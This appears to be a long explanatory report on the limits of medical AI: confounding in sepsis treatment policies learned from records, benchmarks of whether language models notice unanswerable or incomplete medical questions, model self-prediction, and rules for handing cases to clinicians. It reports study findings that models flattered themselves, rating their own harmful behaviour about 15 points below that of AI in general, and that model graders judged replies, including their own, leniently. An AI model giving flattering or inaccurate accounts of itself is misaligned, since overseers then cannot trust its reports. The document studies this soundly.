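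### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Karlsson and Krijthe distinguish tests for confounding from sensitivity analysis, which calculates how confounding of a given strength would change the result. A well-known example is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017 and which is calculated from the risk ratio (RR). In both worlds, 30% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients died, so RR = 30% ÷ 20% = 1.5.

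Let a be how many times more common the hidden factor is among treated patients than untreated ones, and let b be how many times it raises the risk of death. The factor can multiply the apparent risk ratio by at most:

ab / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the strength at which a hidden factor with a = b could just account for the whole apparent effect. Setting the expression equal to RR and solving for a gives:

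E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For RR = 1.5, this is 1.5 + √0.75 ≈ 2.37. After adjustment for the recorded features, a hidden factor could explain away the drug's apparent harm if it were 2.37 times as common among treated patients as among untreated patients and made death 2.37 times as likely. If one of these links were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. When a treatment appears protective, the calculation uses 1 ÷ RR in place of RR.

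Severity in world B exceeds both figures. It is four times as common among treated patients and makes death up to six times as likely. The expression then equals 24 ÷ 9, or about 2.67, so an apparent risk ratio of 1.5 could reflect a true one as low as 0.56. The true ratio in world B is 22.5% ÷ 35%, or about 0.64.

The E-value is also 2.37 in world A, where there is no confounding, because it depends only on the apparent risk ratio. It measures how easily a hidden factor could explain the result, but it is not evidence that such a factor exists. A system could easily report it beside each recommendation, but someone who knows the disease would have to judge whether a factor of that strength is likely. Language models can suggest possible factors, but the records would still lack measurements of them.

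### A treatment policy learned from records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors raise the pressure with fluids given into a vein and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give and when. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that learned from hospital records how to make these decisions.

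The AI Clinician used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest reward. It was trained on 17,083 admissions to intensive care in Boston. The researchers divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 groups, called states, according to the patient's measurements. Each of the 25 possible treatments combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The program received 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. From the records, it estimated how each treatment changed a patient's chance of moving from one state to another, and it chose the treatment with the highest expected reward in each state.

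The AI Clinician generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. According to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, it matched or improved on the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. But the records could not directly show what would have happened to patients if doctors had followed the system's advice. Estimates of those outcomes were right only if patients in the same state who received different treatments were otherwise comparable.

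That is a demanding assumption. A doctor may give more of a drug because the patient looks grey and confused. Grouping also discards recorded information. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) point out that a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover after a vasopressor within four hours. The summary of those four hours could then show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, from which the program might learn to give the drug to patients who do not need it.

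Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that they had limited the system to treatments doctors gave reasonably often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the treatment the system recommended. This is a useful positivity check, though in the other 237 states 5% or fewer had received it.

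Positivity is also harder to achieve over a series of decisions. The average patient's record covered about 14 four-hour blocks. If doctors had an even chance of choosing the recommended treatment each time, only about one patient in 16,000 would receive it throughout. The researchers' test set contained 3,417 patients, so it would probably include no such patient.

Komorowski and colleagues also checked their model by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' usual treatment. It predicted a death rate of 22.47%, almost the same as the real 22.5%. The close match shows that the model reproduced what had happened under that treatment, but not that it could predict the effect of a different one. Models of worlds A and B would both predict the 25% death rate in their shared records, but would lead to opposite decisions about whether to use the drug.

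### Rating the policy without trying it

Evidence for the AI Clinician included records from other hospitals, in which mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its advice. Researchers still use this kind of comparison. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports one for a newer algorithm, validated on nearly 11,000 patients.

Comparing death rates between patients whose care matched a system's advice and other patients can make harmful advice look good. Suppose a system advises doctors never to give the drug. In world B, following this advice for everyone would raise deaths from 250 to 350. Yet in the records, 20% of patients whose care matched the advice died, compared with 30% of the others. External validation would not reveal the harm if doctors elsewhere also gave the drug mainly to severe patients.

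Komorowski and colleagues also estimated the policy's value with weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the advice. For patient i, with treatment a_t in state s_t at each step t, the weight is:

w_i = product over all steps of P(a_t | s_t, AI policy) / P(a_t | s_t, doctors' policy)

The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' rewards R_i:

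value = Σ w_i R_i / Σ w_i

If the policy is never to treat, every treated patient in world B has a weight of 0 and every untreated patient a weight of 2. The method predicts a death rate of 20%, but the true rate under this policy would be 35%. The formula corrects only for differences between patients that the recorded state captures.

Jeter and colleagues noticed a similar problem in the original results. In most of the 500 versions of the model, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this comparison excludes every patient who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit from the same bias, because it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them.

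The reply explains the result, but it also concedes that the method can rate a dangerous policy above real doctors. The AI Clinician's policy was very different from giving no drugs, so its score may not have been inflated in the same way or to the same extent. But the size of the bias in that score can't be determined from the records, so Jeter and colleagues were right to distrust it.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. They rebuilt the system with 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors, and used one-hour blocks. Their version recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that the model was different, the patients were sicker and the example was a single chosen case. They also thought it odd that the patient's doctors had tolerated such low pressure for more than ten hours, and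 suggested that outside factors probably explained it. That is a reasonable defence of the doctors, but unrecorded reasons for treatment also cause hidden confounding.

The two groups also disagreed about the validation data. Jeter and colleagues calculated that 83.5% of the patients in it had sepsis, an implausibly high figure that they blamed on biased exclusions. Komorowski and colleagues included patients whom that calculation had left out and got 10.4%. Komorowski's group had excluded hospitals with unreliable records, and said the data contained over 10,000 different labels for prescriptions of one vasopressor. Excluding those hospitals was sensible, but it made the remaining sample less representative.

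Researchers can test these methods directly in a simulation by running the policy and seeing what happens. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag with simulated sepsis patients. Weighted importance sampling and a model learned from the data both gave optimistic estimates of a new policy, but the policy performed poorly in the simulator. The simulation was much simpler than a hospital, but that is no reason to expect the methods to be more reliable on real patients.

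*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used patient records to estimate the value of an AI system's advice, and also had experts rate the possible treatments for each patient. The expert ratings do not depend on which past patients happened to receive a drug, but the experts may be wrong, since the best treatment for sepsis is in dispute.

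### Later safety work

Komorowski and colleagues had always described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept, and in 2019 they called it "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Several of them later tested whether it would recommend decisions that experts considered dangerous. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four such decisions and counted how often doctors had made them in 984,269 blocks of patient data.

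| Decision counted as unsafe | Times the situation arose | How often doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| The highest vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| The highest fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

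The original AI Clinician made significantly fewer of these decisions than doctors in three of the four situations. The difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision. Unsafe decisions made up about 2.2% of the doctors' decisions and 1.9% of the retrained system's, a relative reduction of 12%.

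A rule against an obviously dangerous dose is valuable because it does not rely on the policy's estimated value. But it covers only the dangers that somebody thought to include, and the same hidden reasons can affect which decisions look dangerous. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some patients with untreated low blood pressure were probably near the end of life, despite efforts to exclude them. Others may have needed unusually high blood pressure because of bleeding around the brain. Doctors would then have had good reason for some of the "unsafe" decisions.

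Retraining did not solve the evaluation problem. The estimated value was 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the safer one and 0 for the doctors. If the rewards were still 100 for survival and −100 for death, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived, which is hard to believe for patients with sepsis in intensive care.

### Studies in hospitals

The developers next planned to run the system on live data. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes a study in four British intensive care units to check that the software worked reliably. A second study was planned with 64 participants. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* describes a plan to ask clinicians whether they agreed with each suggested dose, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it automatically. The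 registry record *AI Clinician XP2*, retrieved in June 2026, listed the study's status as unknown and had not changed since February 2023.

Both studies were observational. They could show whether the software runs and whether clinicians accept its advice, but not whether patients live longer when doctors follow it. Testing that would require a trial that randomly assigned patients, or whole intensive care units, to treatment with or without the advice.

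However, trials have tested the general approach that the AI Clinician recommended. The American CLOVERS trial compared fluids with early vasopressors in 1,563 adults and found similar outcomes (Medical Xpress, 2023). The more recent ARISE FLUIDS trial, run in emergency departments, compared less fluid and early vasopressors with more fluid and later vasopressors. *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial* (St Emlyn's) reports that patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital (95% confidence interval for the difference, −2.7 to 2.7 days). Fluid on the lungs affected 0.6% of the early-vasopressor group and 5.0% of the group given more fluid.

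These results make it less likely that a general move towards vasopressors would save many lives, and any large benefit would have to come from choosing the right patients. They do not refute the AI Clinician, which adjusts doses to each patient and is designed for intensive care.

Studies of records are much less consistent. Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues (2026), in *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, reviewed two randomised trials and nine observational studies. Neither trial found a difference in its main outcome. Among the observational studies, four linked earlier vasopressors to lower mortality, one linked them to higher mortality and three found no association. Hamadtalla and colleagues consider confounding a plausible reason for the conflict, because the sickest patients receive vasopressors soonest. The studies also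 defined "early" differently, with limits from 25 minutes to three hours, so they may have disagreed partly because they were studying different treatments.

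## What language models can tell about gaps in their data and knowledge

A doctor who knows that the sickest patients get vasopressors soonest can suspect hidden confounding in a study of those drugs, even if the study's records do not show how ill each patient looked. A language model is a program that learns to write from large amounts of text. Unlike a program trained only on the study's records, it might also flag this possible confounding, because its training text includes much of what doctors have published about how they choose treatments.

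A language model could do well at one of three tasks and badly at the others: finding flaws in someone else's data, noticing that a description of a patient leaves out something important, and detecting the limits of its own knowledge, for example about a kind of patient that its training text rarely mentioned.

### Medical questions that have no answer

In 2025, Maxime Griot and colleagues published MetaMedQA, a test of whether language models can identify medical questions they cannot answer. It has 1,373 multiple-choice questions, most in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each offers four ordinary answers, plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". The last option is correct for 162 questions. Of these, 100 are about the Glianorex, an organ the researchers invented, and the others are faulty, for example because they refer to a missing image.

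In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) ran the test in September 2026 on GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, and on Jev. Jev is a model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text.

| Correct choice | Questions | GPT-6 Sol chose it | Jev chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four ordinary answers | 1,096 | 94.6% | 86.5% |
| "None of the above" | 115 | 73.9% | 53.9% |
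| "I don't know or cannot answer" | 162 | 8.6% | 10.5% |

GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know" only 16 times in the whole test, and 14 of those choices were right. In the original study, GPT-4o, a much older model, chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of the unanswerable questions.

The prompts for GPT-6 Sol and Jev did not warn that some questions might be unanswerable. According to Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, adding such a warning in the original study raised the share of unanswerable questions that GPT-4o identified from 3.7% to between 44.4% and 51.8%. Much of the failure may therefore come from assuming that exam questions have answers, as a human candidate would. Even with the warning, GPT-4o missed about half of the unanswerable questions. A hospital could put the same warning in every prompt, but it would need to know how many answerable questions the model would then refuse.

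The scoring is also debatable, because "None of the above" is a defensible answer to a question about an organ that does not exist. GPT-6 Sol chose it for 28 of the 100 Glianorex questions and "I don't know" for 9. Accepting both would raise its score on these questions to 37%, but it picked an ordinary answer for the other 63. It also picked an ordinary answer for 55 of the 62 questions that were faulty in other ways.

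*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) makes the more basic objection that a multiple-choice test records a model's first response, but a language model can examine its own reasoning only after it has written something down. Hills gave GPT-4o a MetaMedQA question about "Glianorex Hyperactivity Disorder", and the model chose an ordinary answer and gave reasons for it. When Hills then asked, "Could you be wrong?", it replied that the disorder appeared to be hypothetical or fictional. It also recognised that a disease Hills had made up was fictional, so it had probably not just read about the Glianorex.

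Hills repeated each exchange more than ten times with similar results. The exchanges show that the model could express doubt when someone invited it. But these demonstrations don't show how often the same question would make a model express doubt about a correct answer. If it did so after every answer, its doubt wouldn't help a clinician identify the wrong ones.

### The wording of the test matters

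In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct answer to each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option for 19.2% of the questions and GPT-4o for 38.2%. The researchers counted every other choice as a hallucination.

That seems too harsh, because the questions contained as much information as before. A model could work out the right diagnosis, fail to find it on the list, and still have no reason to call the information insufficient. The change did lower GPT-5's average stated confidence, from 81% to 69%. Its wrong answers were also less dangerous than GPT-4o's in one respect, because it gave them with high confidence on only 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o.

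In another experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues left the questions intact but added warnings that clinical details might be missing. GPT-5's confidence fell only slightly, from 80.9% with no warning to 79.8% with the strongest one. The researchers interpret this as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But no details had been removed and GPT-5 was as accurate as before, so keeping the same confidence was arguably correct.

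In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) added an answer option that matched what was missing from the question. If the correct answer was missing, the new option was that none of the others was correct. If the patient description was missing, it was that there was not enough information. The prompt mentioned that such an option might be the right one. On 300 licensing-exam questions, four models from 2026 chose the new option 78% to 92% of the time. This is far better than the MetaMedQA result, although the models and questions differ and the prompt made the task easier.

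Real patients do not come with a list of options, so Afrasyab also tested the models in conversation. He took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health questions, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A good reply would point out the gap, ask a question or qualify its advice. A model failed if it answered confidently as though nothing were missing. The table shows how often each model failed. For the conversations, language models from the other three companies judged the replies.

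| Model | Correct option removed | Patient description removed | Half of the last message removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.7% | 22.3% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.3% | 17.7% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.3% | 8.7% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.7% | 12.7% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the most failures on the multiple-choice questions and the fewest in conversation. Some of the differences between models could be due to chance, but the reversal supports Hills's view that multiple choice is a poor guide to what a model does when it can write freely.

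The conversation test also has weaknesses. Afrasyab, a physician, checked 33 of the shortened messages and judged 14 still answerable, so a confident reply to them might have been reasonable. In 24 of the 33, the cut fell mid-word, which makes the omission much easier to notice than when a patient forgets to mention a drug.

The four language models that graded the replies were probably too lenient. Two independent clinicians reviewed 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. One accepted 52% and the other 70%, while the four models accepted between 66% and 84%. All four models accepted 31 of the replies, and the stricter clinician rejected 8 of those. GPT-5.5 failed 14% of its own replies, while the other companies' models failed 30% of them. Part of this gap is because GPT-5.5 graded every model leniently, and the rest could be chance because there were so few replies.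 Even so, a hospital should not rely on a model's grades for its own answers.

### Does confidence follow the evidence?

A model that rarely declines to answer may still be less confident when it has less information. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, tested this with descriptions of 45 invented patients who had either probable Alzheimer's disease or memory problems caused by depression. The descriptions varied in how strongly they favoured one diagnosis, and some had conflicting or missing information. The small model gpt-4.1-nano was given each description in three formats. It had to choose a diagnosis, report its confidence and indicate whether more information was needed.

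The model's confidence averaged 85% when strong evidence pointed one way, and 64% when the evidence was balanced and some information was missing. Its confidence was usually higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones (AUROC 0.88). Its responses also included a request for more information in all 27 trials where the evidence was balanced.

These results suggest that a language model's confidence can respond to the quality of the evidence, but the response was too weak. When the evidence favours neither of two diagnoses, confidence should be close to 50%, but the model's averages for such cases ranged from 64% to 71%. It did worst on patients whose symptoms moderately favoured Alzheimer's disease but included some signs of depression. It was right in only 4 of 9 such trials, with an average confidence of 73%. The test covered only one small model and one pair of diagnoses, and the prompt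 asked directly whether information was missing, which may have helped in the same way as the warnings did in MetaMedQA.

The finding is consistent with the MetaMedQA result. GPT-6 Sol's confidence also separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well on that test, with an AUROC of 0.80. But it stated at least 90% confidence in 93% of its answers, including 180 of its 237 errors. These scores were much too high, but a hospital could still make some use of how they ranked the answers if it had enough diagnosed cases to set a suitable threshold.

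### Deciding, asking or deferring

When a model lacks a fact that is easy to obtain, asking for it may be more useful than declining to answer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) therefore let models make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information or pass the case to a clinician. It cites two other benchmarks from 2026 that let models only answer or abstain. One found that models with high diagnostic accuracy could still abstain badly, and the other, MedQAbstain, found that models often answered even when they could abstain.

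Yang and Wu showed three models 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the information on each of 50 artificial patients, which made 200 cases. They did not tell the models how much was hidden. At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 cases. When all the information was visible, Qwen 3.8 27B still requested more in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. These requests were not necessarily wrong, since a doctor might want tests that the artificial records lacked, and nobody had decided what the right action was. But the models had identical evidence, so the differences must come from the models or their settings.

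It is also unclear whether Qwen was good at choosing what to ask. In 105 cases, the researchers compared the effect of giving Qwen the fact it requested with that of giving it a random fact from the same patient's hidden information. Qwen made a diagnosis in 68% of cases with the requested fact and 57% with the random one. Of the diagnoses it made, 65% were right with the requested fact and 67% with the random one. The requested fact seems to have made Qwen more likely to make a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more reliable, although the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

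The option to ask did not make Qwen much safer overall. In the 200 cases, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones when it could only diagnose or abstain, and 78 correct and 30 wrong when it could also ask. It therefore left more work for clinicians and made almost as many mistakes.

### Can a model learn how accurate it is?

A model may lack the knowledge to interpret a patient's description even when the description is complete. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small models to predict, before answering, how accurate they would be on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers tested each model on topics left out of this training.

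Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of the improvement may come from a change of method, because the researchers read the trained predictions from the network's internal activity instead of asking the models for a number.

The researchers then examined what the models had learned to predict. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the correct option. They compared this with its consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours any one option:

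consistency = 1 − H(p) / log M

Here M is the number of options and H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when they are equal. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is about 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is correct, but its accuracy is 97% if that option is correct and 1% if it is not.

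The models' predictions of their chance of being right followed their accuracy on questions close to those used in training, but followed their consistency on less familiar ones. One model, trained on medical questions and tested on other medical topics, made predictions that correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It greatly overestimated its chance of being right on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong answer. The same model's predictions matched its accuracy almost perfectly in arithmetic, where the training and test questions were much more alike.

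Yax and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can detect internally how strongly it favours an answer to any question, but has to learn from being graded whether the answer is true. What it learns applies only to similar questions. The models were small and answered without reasoning, so larger ones may do better. But the explanation would also apply to a large model that had learned the same false statement from many sources.

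Some flaws in training data seem easier to detect than others. A model that has read little about a disease may give varying answers to the same question, so low consistency could be a useful warning of some kinds of epistemic uncertainty. But if the training text repeatedly described the disease wrongly, the model may give the same wrong answer each time, and checking for consistency would not reveal the mistake.

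### Are a model's descriptions of itself about itself?

If a hospital asks a model where its weaknesses lie, the reply may be fluent and plausible but contain nothing specific to that model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve versions of models from six companies behaved in nine tests, none of them medical. One test recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The researchers then asked the models to predict their own behaviour, and asked them the same questions about capable AI systems in general.

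| What the prompt contained | Whom the answers described | Correlation with the model's real behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | AI systems in general | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | The model itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | AI systems in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each describing itself | 0.35 |

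Seeing the exact questions improved the models' predictions, but asking a model about itself did not. The average of other models' predictions about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own prediction did. Averaging removes some random error, which may explain part of that result. But Blandfort and Pawar also found that each model's answers fitted its own behaviour hardly better than that of other models.

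The largest recent models were better at predicting how AI systems behave in general, but not at identifying what was distinctive about themselves. The one clear effect of naming the model as the subject was to make the answers more flattering. Models put their own rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI systems in general.

Training a model on records of its own behaviour sometimes improved its predictions about that behaviour. But the training also changed how the model behaved, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before the training. The improvement did not carry over to other kinds of behaviour.

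### What would show that a model knew its training data were skewed?

Suppose someone asks a medical language model which patients its training data under-represented, and it names women and ethnic minorities. The answer may be correct, but it would be weak evidence that the model can detect gaps in its own data. Many publications describe these gaps in medical data in general, so a model could give the same answer whatever its own training data contained.

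In a better test, researchers would train two copies of the same model, one on records with very few women and the other on records with very few men, without describing the imbalance to either. They would then ask each copy which patients it knew least about. If both repeated the common statement that medical data underrepresents women, only the first would be right, which is no better than chance. The results would be convincing evidence that models can detect gaps in their data only if each copy's answer matched its own data.

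The researchers would also need the comparison that Blandfort and Pawar used. A copy's answers about itself should fit its data better than its answers about AI systems in general do, and better than the other copy's answers. Having each copy predict its error rates for men and for women would also help, since a hospital cares more about those errors than about the mix of the records. The smaller group does not always have more errors, as the retinal photographs showed.

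Neither Yax and colleagues nor Blandfort and Pawar ran this experiment. The closest result is that a model can learn how accurate it is on topics similar to ones it has been graded on. A developer could use this to teach a model that it does badly on, say, kidney disease in older women, but someone would first have to collect diagnosed cases from older women and grade the model's answers. The information about the weakness would then come from the test, not the original training data.

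Even with an exact breakdown of its training data, a model could not tell whether the data were skewed without information about the hospital's patients. A language model may have an advantage here over a risk model trained only on hospital records, because its training text may include the relevant census. It cannot work out the hospital's mix of patients by counting how often that text mentions each kind, because doctors tend to publish reports on unusual cases rather than ordinary ones.

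### Why general knowledge can reveal a flaw in a data set

A language model may be more useful as an auditor of other data than as a judge of itself. In the earlier example of two worlds with identical records, the drug was harmful in world A, while in world B it was beneficial but doctors had given it mainly to severely ill patients. By Bayes' rule:

P(B | records) / P(A | records) = [P(records | B) / P(records | A)] × [P(B) / P(A)]

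The same records are equally likely in both worlds, so the first ratio on the right is 1. Only P(B) / P(A), which represents what the auditor knew beforehand, can help the auditor tell the worlds apart.

An auditor who knows nothing about the drug might consider the two worlds equally likely, both before and after seeing the records. One who has read that doctors usually reserve the drug for the sickest patients might give world B a probability of 90%. Similarly, a language model that had learned from medical writing that asthma is dangerous for pneumonia patients could question the asthma rule, as the doctors did.

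The auditor's background knowledge may also contain mistakes. If most published studies of the drug used records from hospitals that treated the sickest patients, and wrongly concluded that the drug was harmful, a language model might start out favouring world A, and reading the new records would not correct the mistake.

### How reliable would such an audit be?

Naming a possible confounder is much easier than detecting one. A model asked what might distort a drug study will probably mention severity, because this is a common problem. That answer would be right in world B and a false alarm in world A. A researcher can still use a list of possible confounders to check whether the records measure them, but the list does not show that any of them distorted the result.

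A fair test would therefore include data sets with and without a known flaw, and would count false alarms as well as flaws found. It would need many data sets of each kind, because a model that raised no false alarms on 20 sound ones could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 14%. The flaws would also have to be new, because a model could recall well-known ones, such as the asthma pattern and the chest drains, from its training text instead of working them out.

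Sensitivity analysis would need its own test. That test should score a model's calculation of the E-value separately from its judgement of whether any unrecorded factor is strong enough to explain the result.

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also used PubMedQA, in which a model reads the summary of a medical study without its conclusions and decides whether the evidence supports the answer yes, no or maybe. GPT-6 Sol was right about 78.2% of the 500 studies, about the same as a single human annotator. But it answered "maybe" for only 14 of the 55 studies where that was correct. On a measure that gives the three answers equal weight, the human scored 0.72 and GPT-6 Sol about 0.65. This is a serious weakness in an auditor, which has to notice when data do not support a firm conclusion.

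In Yang and Wu's experiment, Qwen's diagnoses were no more reliable with the missing fact it had chosen than with a random one. This also raises doubt about whether models can identify which missing fact matters most. Choosing a question for one patient differs from identifying an unrecorded variable in a data set, but both require judging what would change the conclusion.

Using several models as auditors might add less reliability than expected. In Afrasyab's study, four models from different companies judged the replies, and the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those that all four had accepted. Models trained on much of the same text may miss the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers.

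Blandfort and Pawar's results are more encouraging for an outside auditor. They gave a model records of its own behaviour in some parts of a test and asked it to predict its behaviour in the other parts. A separate model, acting as an analyst, got the same records and the same task. The analyst's predictions correlated with the model's real behaviour at 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the model's own predictions. A hospital would probably learn more about a system's weaknesses by giving its error records to a different model, or to a statistician, than by asking the system itself.

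## Rules for when a system should act and when it should hand over

Once a hospital has estimated how often a system is wrong, it has to decide which cases the system may settle alone. The oldest rule compares the harm of a mistake with the burden of having a clinician review the case. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces this rule to a 1957 paper by C.-K. Chow.

### The threshold rule

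Suppose a system gives its preferred diagnosis a probability p, so its chance of error is 1 − p. Let L be the harm from an error and r the cost of a review, measured in the same units. Acting alone costs (1 − p) × L on average and handing over costs r, so the system should hand over when:

(1 − p) × L > r

Dividing both sides by L gives the threshold:

1 − p > r / L

If an error counts as a loss of 100 and a review as a loss of 2, the system should act alone only when its estimated chance of error is at most 2%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states this rule with a review loss that varies from case to case. If a review at night counts as a loss of 10, because someone has to wake a consultant, the threshold rises to 10%.

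Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose that in breast screening a missed cancer carries a penalty of 1,000, an unnecessary recall 20 and a review 2. For a woman whose risk of cancer is q, the average penalty is 1,000q for clearing her and 20(1 − q) for recalling her. Clearing has a lower penalty than review when her risk is below 0.2%, and recalling does when it is above 90%. The system can therefore act alone in those two ranges and should hand over everyone in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system can follow such a rule without knowing the exact risk, if it knows which of the three ranges the risk falls in.

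Clinicians make mistakes too. If they are wrong in a share e of such cases, handing over costs r + eL, and the system should hand over when:

(1 − p) − e > r / L

If clinicians err in 3% of cases, the threshold rises from 2% to 5%. No matter how unsure the system is, handing over helps only if the clinician is more reliable than the system on that kind of case.

The rule's main weakness is that it assumes the probabilities are accurate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates contain large errors. If a system estimates its chance of error at 1% when it is really 10%, it will act alone at an average cost of 10, when a review would cost 2.

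*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a system to abstain: the case could plausibly belong to more than one class (ambiguity rejection), or it is unlike the training data (novelty rejection). The threshold rule handles ambiguous cases but can miss novel ones, so a hospital needs a separate check for those.

### Fewer errors, more reviews

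A lower threshold for handing over prevents more errors but sends more cases to clinicians. Suppose a system sees 1,000 patients, and its chance of error is 40% for 50 of them, 10% for 150, 3% for 200 and 0.5% for the other 600. Suppose also that clinicians are always right, and that each error counts as a loss of 100 and each review as a loss of 2. The table shows what happens as the system hands over more patients, starting with those it is most likely to get wrong.

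| Cases handed over | Cases the system settles | Expected errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 44 | 4,400 |
| 50 | 950 | 24 | 2,500 |
| 200 | 800 | 9 | 1,300 |
| 400 | 600 | 3 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |

The first 50 reviews prevent 20 errors, and the last 600 prevent three. The cost is lowest when the system hands over the 400 cases with a chance of error above 2%. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's general result from 1970 that the slope of the curve relating errors to handovers equals the threshold. At a threshold of 2%, one more handover prevents about 0.02 errors.

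Developers can also train a system to choose when to abstain. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, describe a scoring system in which the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and α, a value in between, for an abstention. In the example above, α would be 0.02. Alternatively, a developer can set a maximum error rate and look for a rule that meets it. Either target can be converted into the other. Kompa and colleagues report that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain.

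### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong. It returns a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one. The developer first sets aside some diagnosed patients whom the model was not trained on, and gives each of them a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. For a 95% guarantee, the developer finds the score s that about 95% of these patients do not exceed. The set for a new patient then contains every diagnosis that would score s or less, and:

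P(the correct diagnosis is in the set) ≥ 95%

If the new patient comes from the same population as the patients set aside, the new patient's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs, so it has at least a 95% chance of falling within the limit. A natural handover rule is for the system to act when the prediction set contains one diagnosis and hand over when it contains several or none.

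The earlier blood marker example shows what the guarantee leaves out. The model gives every patient who tests positive an 80% risk of disease and every patient who tests negative a risk of zero. Among 1,000 patients at the first hospital, the score is 0 for the 800 negative patients, 0.2 for the 160 positive patients with the disease and 0.8 for the 40 positive patients without it. A limit of 0.2 covers 96% of patients. With that limit, the set contains only "disease" for every positive patient and only "healthy" for every negative patient, so the system never hands over.

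The sets are correct for 96% of patients, as the guarantee requires, but all the errors fall on the positive patients, and 20% of their sets are wrong. This is possible because the guarantee applies to the average over all patients. Kompa and colleagues note that guaranteeing the same accuracy for each individual patient is generally impossible without further assumptions.

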